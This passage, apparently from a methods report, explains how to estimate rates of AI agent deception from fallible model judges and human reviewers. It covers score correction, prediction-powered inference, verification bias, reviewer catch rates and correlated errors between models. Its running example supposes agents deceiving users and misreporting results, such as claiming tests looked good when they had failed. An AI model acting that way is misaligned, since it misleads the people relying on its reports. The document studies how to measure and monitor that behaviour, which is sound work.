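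Automated checks can also expose faults in questions that experts wrote. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, who supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reached the accepted answer on 49. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use.

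Chandra and colleagues made the grading key accept the conventions they had seen in their own runs. A later model that chose a different but equally reasonable convention could still lose the point.

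## The case for correcting scores instead of labels

Many studies use their labels to produce a single number, such as the share of transcripts in which agents deceived their users. Supporters of correcting scores argue that a team can get this number right without getting every label right. Experts carefully label a small set of transcripts, which the team uses to estimate how often its judge raises false alarms and how often it misses real cases. The team then uses these two rates to adjust the number, without correcting the individual labels.

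The case for correcting scores gets stronger as datasets grow. Labelling 100,000 transcripts independently would take about 39,000 hours, a hundred times as long as labelling the laboratory's 1,000. But measuring the judge's error rates to a given precision takes the same number of expert labels for either dataset.

Few teams correct scores this way. Most pipelines treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on informal fixes such as combining several prompts, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

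### From the judge's rate to the true rate

The share of transcripts that a judge marks "yes" depends on three quantities. Prevalence is the share that are truly deceptive. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive transcripts that the judge marks "yes", and specificity is the share of honest ones that it marks "no". As with a fallible inspector's apparent error rate, the "yes" marks combine the deceptive transcripts that the judge catches with the honest ones that it misjudges:

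apparent rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose agents deceived their users in 1% of the laboratory's 1,000 transcripts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It marks "yes" on nine of the ten deceptive transcripts and about 50 of the 990 honest ones. The apparent rate is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate.

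To undo the error, collect the terms that contain prevalence:

apparent rate = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

prevalence = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085 / 0.85, which is 1%.

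With this judge, false alarms and missed cases balance when a third of the transcripts are deceptive. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below a third and too low when it is above. The raw rate also understates changes in the true rate, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the true rate rose from 1% to 11%, the raw rate would rise by 8.5 points instead of 10.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. For most true rates, 95% confidence intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true rate. Intervals based on the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

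### The uncertainty that correction adds

The laboratory has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and any error in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for its variance:

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here a is the apparent rate among n transcripts, π is the prevalence, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The laboratory estimates Sp from m₀ honest transcripts and Se from m₁ deceptive ones.

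An estimate of the judge's specificity from 200 honest transcripts with trusted labels has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. Correction multiplies this by 0.99 / 0.85, giving about 1.8 points, which is more than the rate itself. Adding the uncertainty from the judge's "yes" count brings the total to about 2 points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to roughly 5%. The corrected rate can also be negative. If the judge marked 4.5% of the transcripts "yes", the corrected rate would be −0.6%, which analysts would report as zero.

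Uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters here, because so few transcripts are deceptive. The laboratory should therefore use nearly all its expert labels on honest transcripts. But reducing the uncertainty from specificity to 0.5 points would take about 2,600 labeled honest transcripts, far more than the dataset contains.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the average directly without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many machine predictions and few trusted measurements. For the laboratory, it works as follows:

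1. A person labels a random 200 of the 1,000 transcripts.
2. The judge labels all 1,000. Suppose it marks 47 of the other 800 "yes", or 5.9%.
3. The laboratory subtracts the judge's label from the person's on each of the 200, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If the person marked two "yes" and the judge marked 12, the average correction is (2 − 12) / 200, or −5 points.
4. It adds this correction to the judge's rate, which gives 0.9%.

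In symbols, with N transcripts that only the judge labels and n that both label:

estimate = (sum of the judge's labels on the N)/N + (sum of human label − judge's label on the n)/n

The estimate is right on average no matter how poor the judge is. With large enough samples, a 95% interval still contains the true rate about 95% of the time, but a poor judge makes the interval wider.

The guarantee holds only if the 200 transcripts are a random sample of the ones under study, the laboratory did not tune the judge's prompt on them, and the human labels are correct. If the person caught 90% of deceptive transcripts but wrongly marked 2% of honest ones as deceptive, the method would on average report 2.9% instead of the true 1%. A team that corrects its scores therefore has good reason to have two people label the trusted sample independently.

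A valid interval may still be a wide one. *PPI++* (2023) points out that when the predictions are inaccurate, the original method can do worse than using the human labels alone. Its solution is a weight, λ, that sets how far to trust the judge:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the N − judge's average on the n)

At λ = 0 the judge's labels have no effect, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones, and is about 0.12 in the example. The table compares four ways of using the same 200 human labels, treating the 1,000 transcripts as a sample of the agents' work in general.

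| Method | Standard error of the deception rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen estimator | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | 1.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.70 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.67 points |

These are large-sample approximations, and a sample with about two deceptive transcripts is small for them. But the order of the methods fits the theory. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when the human-labelled items are a random sample. In this example, using the human labels alone works better than either method, and even giving the judge the best weight barely improves on that.

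### How much human labelling a judge can save

The small gain is not peculiar to this method. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that no unbiased estimate from randomly sampled yes/no labels can do better than the weighted version. Even with unlimited judge labels, the judge can multiply the value of the human ones by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, is at most one half when the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. In that case, using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels.

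The condition is easy to meet when bad behaviour is rare. The agents were honest in 99% of the transcripts, which counts as their score, and the judge agrees with people on about 95%. Most of its "yes" marks are therefore its own mistakes and reveal little about the agents. Agreement is a poor guide to a judge's value in such cases, since a program that always answered "no" would agree with people on 99% of transcripts and add nothing. The same judge is much more useful when deception is common:

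| True deception rate | Judge's raw rate | Most that 200 human labels can be worth with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 230 labels |
| 10% | 13.5% | 451 labels |
| 50% | 47.5% | 725 labels |

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when the strongest judges assessed a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, the gains always stayed below a factor of two. Scoring each MMLU answer by the probability the judge assigned to it, instead of as right or wrong, increased the gains, but they still stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

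Better judges and easier tasks can change the result. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, none of the judges gave a more precise estimate than using the same human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbots, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. A laboratory could look for a similar advantage by giving its judge an easier task than the agent had, such as comparing one claim with one log entry.

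### Reusing the trusted sample

Supporters of the older Rogan-Gladen estimator respond that it avoids the fresh random sample that prediction-powered inference needs for each agent. It needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which a laboratory could measure once and reuse. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid even if the trusted set contains a different share of deceptive transcripts, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates. With 5,000 honest transcripts in a permanent trusted set, the contribution from specificity would fall to about 0.4 points for every agent the laboratory tested.

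But a judge's error rates may depend on which agent's work it is grading. Suppose a new agent writes longer reports and the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 93%. If the true rate is still 1%, the judge marks 7.8% of the transcripts "yes", and the old correction gives an estimate of 3.3%. The large trusted set would narrow the interval around that wrong estimate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind. The study measured judges by Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. J is 0.85 for the laboratory's judge and zero for a judge that guesses. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both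 models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. On mathematics questions, the judges' J differed much less between the two models.

Any mismatch in the error rates has an effect proportional to 1/J, so reuse is most dangerous with a weak judge. Fiedler recommends labelling some of each model's answers, reporting J for each model, and checking whether the values differ. The interval for the difference must include zero for reuse to be safe, but this does not prove that it is. These checks require some of the labelling that reuse was meant to save.

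### Checking only the flagged transcripts

A laboratory might calculate its judge's sensitivity and specificity from existing human reviews of the transcripts that the judge marked "yes". This produces verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences which cases get a definitive check.

In the extreme case, people read only the "yes" transcripts, so every deceptive transcript they find is one the judge caught and every honest one is a false alarm. Sensitivity then appears to be 100% and specificity 0%. Checking a few of the other transcripts reduces the bias but does not remove it. Cronin and Vickers (2008) show this in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, using an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer and those with abnormal results are much more likely to have a biopsy.

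| Scan result | All patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers (91% sensitivity) and was normal for 35 of the 60 patients without cancer (58% specificity). But doctors had biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones.

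Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each row of the table to everyone in that row, as the last column shows. With this correction, the scan catches 67 of about 117 cancers. Its sensitivity is 57%, much lower than it first seemed, and its specificity is 91%.

The correction assumes that, within each row, patients who had biopsies resemble those who did not. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that this assumption fails if doctors also used other information to choose patients for biopsy. In the laboratory, it would fail if reviewers picked the "no" transcripts that looked suspicious. Reviewers can avoid this by checking a random sample of the "no" transcripts and then weighting the results in the same way.

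Medical researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Random sampling removes the bias, but the estimate of sensitivity can still be very unstable. In the scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

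The laboratory would face an extreme version of this. Its judge marked 941 transcripts "no", and only one of them is deceptive. A random sample of 100 of those would miss that transcript about nine times in ten, and the judge's sensitivity, which is actually 90%, would then appear to be 100%. If the sample did include it, it would count as 9.4 transcripts and the estimate would fall to 49%.

The deception rate is easier to estimate than the judge's sensitivity. If people label all 59 transcripts the judge marked "yes" and a random 100 of the others, the weighted estimate of the rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Labelling 159 transcripts chosen entirely at random would give a standard error of about 0.8. Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to this design, because the chance that a person reads a transcript depends on the judge's label. For rare behaviour, this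 is the most convincing argument for correcting scores.

### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Studies often compare groups as well as estimating a single rate. The laboratory might ask whether agents deceive more often in database tasks than in other tasks. If the judge misreads database logs, the comparison could show a false difference or hide a real one.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of choices such as which model or prompt to use, whether or not the researcher intended it. They had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain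 contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. With equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference, the error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. The best models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which today's models far surpass, so the rates may now be lower. But in one task, even some labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure led to wrong conclusions half the time.

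Researchers could choose the model and prompt, which gave them great freedom to find what they wanted. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. A laboratory can limit this freedom by fixing its judge model and prompt before it sees any results.

Baumann and colleagues also tested ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones still produced false positives in 30% to 38% of cases where no difference existed. Statistical corrections related to prediction-powered inference brought this rate close to the usual 5%, but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%.

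This seriously challenges the case for correction, because in theory a well-chosen weight should make the judge's labels at least harmless. The methods may fall short because they have to estimate the weight from the same small human sample. Using human labels alone doesn't solve the problem either, given the 20% error rate. Many of those errors probably occurred because small samples missed differences visible in the full data.

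### Labels that people use one at a time

A corrected average does not show which labels are wrong. After the laboratory adjusts its rate from 5.85% to 1%, 50 of the 59 transcripts labelled "yes" are still honest. A developer who trained a monitor on those 59 would mostly be showing it honest behaviour labelled as deception. Training on faulty labels did measurable harm in the MedCalc-Bench experiment, and correcting the benchmark's average score would not have prevented it. The wrong labels would also mislead anyone who used them to rank transcripts for investigation.

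Some methods try to correct the judge's score on each item instead, but this can make the results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes a judge's preference for features such as length before picking out the best answers. On a set of machine-written summaries, people also tended to rate the longer ones higher. Removing the judge's preference lowered the share of the best summaries the method found from 52% to 43%. Removing it helped only where people did not share the preference.

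Supporters can reply that a team should decide what its labels are for before choosing how to check them. If the laboratory wants only a rate, it can correct the rate. If it also wants training examples, the 159 readings already include every transcript marked "yes", so it can fix those 50 false alarms without reading any more transcripts. The one deceptive transcript that the judge marked "no" would probably remain in the training data as an example of honesty.

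## How many wrong labels people catch when reviewing AI output

The four views differ partly over facts, beginning with how often people notice that a label they are reviewing is wrong. All four rely to some extent on people noticing wrong labels, since even independent labelling ends with an adjudicator who has to reject one of two proposed labels.

Most of the examples so far assume that reviewers who see a proposed label catch 70% of the wrong ones. At that rate, reviewers who read all 1,000 of the laboratory's transcripts miss 29 of the 97 original errors. At 30%, they would miss 68. Measured catch rates vary at least that widely, depending mainly on the kind of error.

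### Checking figures against emissions tables

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 US crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers those of its energy suppliers, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions.

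The researchers wrote the figures themselves instead of using AI output, so that they would know which ones were wrong. They modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made in the same task, and took the correct values from an earlier dataset that experts had labelled in two steps.

Everyone saw the same ten tables, but the researchers scored only the last seven. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure. The last column below shows how many errors would remain if all 97 of the laboratory's wrong labels were of that kind.

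| What was wrong with the figure | Share caught | Errors left out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% | 17 |
| Value taken from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | 22 |
| Value that broke the rules for what counts | 31% | 67 |

The rules required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes. Participants had read the rules in a tutorial and could see them at the bottom of every screen, but more than two-thirds still accepted a figure that broke them.

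They also rejected correct figures. For a table from BlackBerry, only 21% accepted the correct value that was suggested. Recognising that it was correct took some knowledge of the two ways companies account for purchased electricity.

The average catch rate was about 67%, assuming the four wrong figures were one mistyped value, one from the wrong year, one from the wrong scope and one that broke the rules. This is close to the 70% assumed for the laboratory. The overcorrection rate was much higher than the assumed 2%. Participants judged about 67% of all seven figures correctly, which implies that they rejected about a third of the correct ones, or one in ten if the BlackBerry table is left out.

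Reviewers who corrected 67% of the wrong labels but changed 10% of the correct ones to wrong ones would raise the number of wrong labels in the laboratory's 1,000 transcripts from 97 to 122. The laboratory's reviewers would probably do better than this, since they would have more training than crowd workers. But they would also have less reason to expect errors, because only about 10% of the laboratory's labels were wrong to begin with, compared with more than half of the scored figures in the experiment.

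The laboratory's catch rate would depend on its mix of errors. Overlooking a failed test in a log is similar to reading the wrong cell of a table, while deciding whether "the tests look good" counts as deception is more like applying the emissions rules. About 50 of the 97 wrong labels began with a misread fact. If reviewers caught 80% of those and 31% of the other 47, they would catch 56% overall and miss 42.

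### Effort, pay and attitudes to AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's recommendations. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned participants to several conditions that might strengthen or weaken it.

Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. The other half also had to enter the right value. This second group rejected fewer figures, missing more of the wrong ones but marking fewer correct ones as incorrect. In a direct comparison, overall accuracy was slightly higher when participants had to enter a correction, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028). But in the regression, which also accounts for participants' demographics, attitudes and time on the task, accuracy did not change.

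The two percentage points hardly matter, but the trade-off between overcorrecting labels and missing errors could. About nine in ten of the laboratory's labels are already correct, so for every 1,000 labels, lowering the overcorrection rate by one point would keep nine correct labels from being changed, while lowering the catch rate by one point would leave one more wrong label in place. Asking reviewers to cite the log line that contradicts a label might therefore do more good than harm. For teams that worry more about missed errors, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections.

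Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. They could earn £0.75 on top of £1.95 for the task if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Participants may also have been trying their best already, and a larger bonus could not have improved their knowledge of carbon accounting.

Whether a participant's first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made little difference to how they treated the next seven.

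Attitudes to AI were more clearly associated with performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Rejecting correct figures would do more harm in a dataset with few errors. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait of sceptical people may explain the result. But they warn that AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people, may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems.

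The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. Some participants who accepted a figure that broke the rules might have chosen the same figure unaided, so the 31% catch rate does not measure how much harm automation bias did. The task was also too short to show the effects of fatigue.

### Subjective labels and inflated agreement

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included people who worked without AI help. The study's 410 crowd workers read excerpts from community conversations and chose the labels that applied. The main set had 200 excerpts from New York discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

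Some groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as choices already highlighted on the form.

When people worked unaided, a majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When they could see its suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were presented. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, and it rose most when the suggestions were highlighted.

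The suggestions did not save time. People who saw them spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who did not, though an extra question about the suggestions may account for some of the difference. The people who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

The suggestions could also have changed a study's findings. Without suggestions, a majority of people marked four excerpts as showing that someone had based a vaccination decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as plain text, a majority marked 19 excerpts that way.

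GPT-4 also appeared to perform much better when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who worked without suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

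People were not necessarily wrong to follow the models. These labels had no agreed correct answer, and unaided crowd workers showed only low to moderate agreement with each other, so a suggestion may sometimes have helped them notice something they had missed. But a team that built a benchmark only from assisted labels would report a score of 0.79 and could not know that labels from unaided people would have given the same model 0.47.

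Reviewers who have seen the same suggestion can also agree with each other because they both accepted it. Suppose two people review the laboratory's 1,000 labels. Each independently catches 31% of the 97 wrong ones, and neither changes a correct one. They agree on about 96% of transcripts, but each leaves 67 errors in place, including 46 that both accepted. Now suppose two other people label the transcripts from scratch, and each independently gets 5% wrong. They agree on only 90.5% of transcripts, but each makes 50 errors, of which they share two or three. An adjudicator who read only the disagreements would see nearly all of the second pair's errors but miss the 46 that the first pair shared.

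### Source data verification and other inspection

Clinical researchers have checked study data against original records, a practice called source data verification, for much longer. Hamidi and colleagues trace the earliest reported case to 1746. Their review of 28 articles could not establish how accurate the practice is, because 12 were opinion pieces or literature reviews and the other 16 reported only relative numbers, such as how many problems one kind of check found that another had missed.

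Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors the monitors missed, and so requires a version of the data known to be correct. One of the 16 studies used full verification as its standard, but its authors acknowledged that errors remained and did not calculate sensitivity or specificity. ADAMON, the German comparison of extensive and risk-adapted monitoring, counted the problems monitors found and those they missed, but only for informed consent. The studies also differed in whether they counted errors or discrepancies and whether they included minor findings, so Hamidi and colleagues could not pool them.

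The number of changes monitors make is little help in estimating the number of errors unless we know what share of errors they catch. In the I-SPY COVID trial, monitors' checks coincided with changes to 0.36% of fields. If every change corrected an error, the original error rate would be 0.45% if monitors caught 80% of errors and 1.2% if they caught 30%. Hamidi and colleagues find it ironic that trial staff must keep calibration records for every device they use, while no comparable rule covers the people who check the data.

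Research on inspection in other fields offers a rough guide. Garza and colleagues' review of data processing methods cites error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection. If these are the shares of defects that inspectors missed, the inspectors caught 70% to 84%, which is close to what Beck and colleagues measured for mistyped digits and misplaced values. But Garza and colleagues mention the range only briefly, while arguing that visual checks of scanned forms probably work less well than automatic ones, and they do not describe the inspectors' tasks. The range is therefore weak evidence about reviewers who have to judge whether an agent was deceptive.

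### AI with a human check compared with people alone

Reviewers can miss many of a model's errors and still produce data as good as people would produce without the model, because people make errors too. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared data extraction with and without a model's help during six systematic reviews, which collect and summarise the research on a medical question. The work involved extracting 9,341 items of data from 63 published studies.

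The design appears in a 2024 talk by Gartlehner, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*. Two teams separately extracted data from the same studies. One team had a person extract the data and the other used a version of Claude, and in both teams a separate person checked the extracted data. Adjudicators then compared the results without knowing which team had produced which, and consulted the published study where the results differed. A second adjudicator reviewed every difference, and a third settled any dispute between the first two.

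The breakdown by type of error comes from the 2025 version of Gartlehner's talk. A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected.

| Result | AI with a human check | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Made-up data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

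The AI-assisted team was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The difference in major errors could be due to chance. Made-up data was the only type of error more common with AI, and the person checking missed about 75 made-up values.

This is good evidence that a model can replace the first of two people in this kind of work. But many of the facts were stated in the published study, and the people were working on real systematic reviews, so the result may not carry over to crowd workers or to judgements about deception. The models used were Claude versions from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet. Current models are far more capable and would probably make fewer errors, though the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

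The final accuracy also isn't enough to calculate the catch rate. An error rate of 9.0% after checking could mean that the model got 12% of items wrong and the reviewer caught a quarter of those errors, or that the model got 30% wrong and the reviewer caught 70% of them.

If both teams made the same mistake, it could also have counted as correct. But many differences were not errors. The teams differed on 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so on at least 2.8% of items they differed and neither was wrong. For example, one team might report a trial's results for everyone assigned to a treatment, and the other only for those who followed the trial's rules.

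People who check a colleague's work also miss many errors. Gartlehner's 2025 talk cites earlier studies that found error rates of 34% to 36% when one person extracts the data and 16% to 24% when a second person verifies it. These ranges imply that verification removed roughly 30% to 55% of errors, net of any it introduced. This is a rough estimate because the ranges come from several studies, but it is well below the 70% assumed for the laboratory.

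### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

The laboratory does not have to borrow a catch rate from another field. It can measure its own by planting errors, which means mixing labels it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' work. Beck and colleagues used invented errors in their experiment, and they suggest that future studies spread such items throughout a task. That would also show whether reviewers become less careful as they tire. For the laboratory, the procedure could be:

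1. Two experts independently label a set of transcripts and settle any differences.
2. The laboratory attaches the wrong label to some of these transcripts and the right label to the rest.
3. It mixes them at random into the reviewers' ordinary work, without revealing which they are.
4. It calculates the catch rate from the planted errors and the overcorrection rate from the correct labels.
5. It restores the experts' labels before anyone uses the dataset.

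If reviewers correct 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 83%. The laboratory would need to plant about 320 errors to narrow the interval to five percentage points on either side.

It can then estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed:

estimated real errors = real errors corrected / catch rate

Suppose the reviewers corrected 68 real errors. At a catch rate of 70%, there were about 97 errors to begin with, so about 29 remain. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number remaining could be from 14 to 51. The laboratory would also need an expert to read every label the reviewers changed, because some of those labels were correct before the change.

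The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. Reversing the labels on randomly chosen transcripts is easy, but many of the resulting errors would be obvious, such as a "yes" for deception on a transcript in which the agent openly reported that its tests had failed. The model's real errors are probably concentrated in harder cases. The laboratory could instead take real errors that its experts have found and show them to reviewers who have not seen those transcripts. At an error rate of 9.7%, the experts would have to read about 515 transcripts to find 50 errors.

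The mix of planted errors also affects the measured catch rate. Suppose again that reviewers catch 80% of misread facts and 31% of other errors. If four in five of the planted errors were misread facts, reviewers would appear to catch 70% of errors, although they would catch only 56% of the real ones. The laboratory can avoid this by measuring the catch rate for each kind of error separately and weighting each rate by how common that kind is in the dataset.

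Planting many errors might make reviewers more suspicious than usual. Adding 50 would raise the share of wrong labels from 9.7% to about 14%. The emissions experiment suggests this effect may be small, since people who began with three wrong figures did not treat later figures very differently.

To test whether seeing the model's label causes the misses, the laboratory could also show the transcripts with planted errors to a second, randomly chosen group of reviewers without the labels. If this group misjudges the same transcripts about as often, the laboratory needs a clearer definition or better-trained reviewers, and hiding the model's labels would achieve little. If the group does much better, the laboratory has a strong reason to have people label from scratch.

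## Whether errors at different stages are independent

Hiding the model's labels from reviewers helps only if the reviewers then mislabel different transcripts from the ones the model mislabels. The same is true of any second check, by a person or another model. Suppose two labellers each mislabel 5% of the laboratory's 1,000 transcripts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25%, or two or three transcripts. If their errors are fully dependent, both are wrong on the same 50, and comparing their labels exposes none of them.

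Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula:

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate labellers always go wrong together. With 5% error rates, the formula gives:

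| Correlation | Transcripts both get wrong | Share of one labeller's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 21.5 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 40.5 | 19% |
| 1 | 50 | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 multiplies the number of hidden errors by almost five. The last column assumes yes/no labels, where two wrong labels always match. If a label has many possible values, two labellers can both be wrong and still disagree, which alerts the adjudicator.

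### Voting among copies of one model

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 between the errors in repeated answers from one model, and 0.42 between the errors of different models with similar accuracy.

Repeated runs differ because models choose their words partly at random. A majority vote removes most mistakes that come from this chance variation, but not a misreading that every run shares. Suppose a model misreads 30 of the 1,000 transcripts every time and has a 2% chance of error on each of the others. One run produces about 49 wrong labels. A majority vote of three runs produces about 31, and adding more runs would not bring the total below 30. Ye and colleagues required most of five Gemini runs to agree on a new MedCalc-Bench label, and that rule has the same limit.

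In Chen's comparison, votes from three different models of similar accuracy beat votes from three answers by the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company matched more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

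Wrong answer keys may explain part of this. If a key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is counted as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent errors. Kim and colleagues treated the published keys as correct.

The overlap also appears in newer and more specialised tests. On a benchmark of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

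Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the formula is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This gives 2.2 effective votes for the nine judges, and adding more similar judges would never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Kohli's figure for human annotators on these items was 5.8 effective votes.

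Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer in that study and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority readings. People also disagree about deception labels, so the result is still relevant to the laboratory.

An average correlation can also understate how often every model in a large panel gets the same problem wrong. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model missed the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models implied a rate of only about 2%. Some of the 17 may be faulty, since *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* treats unanimous disagreement with a label as a sign that the label is wrong.

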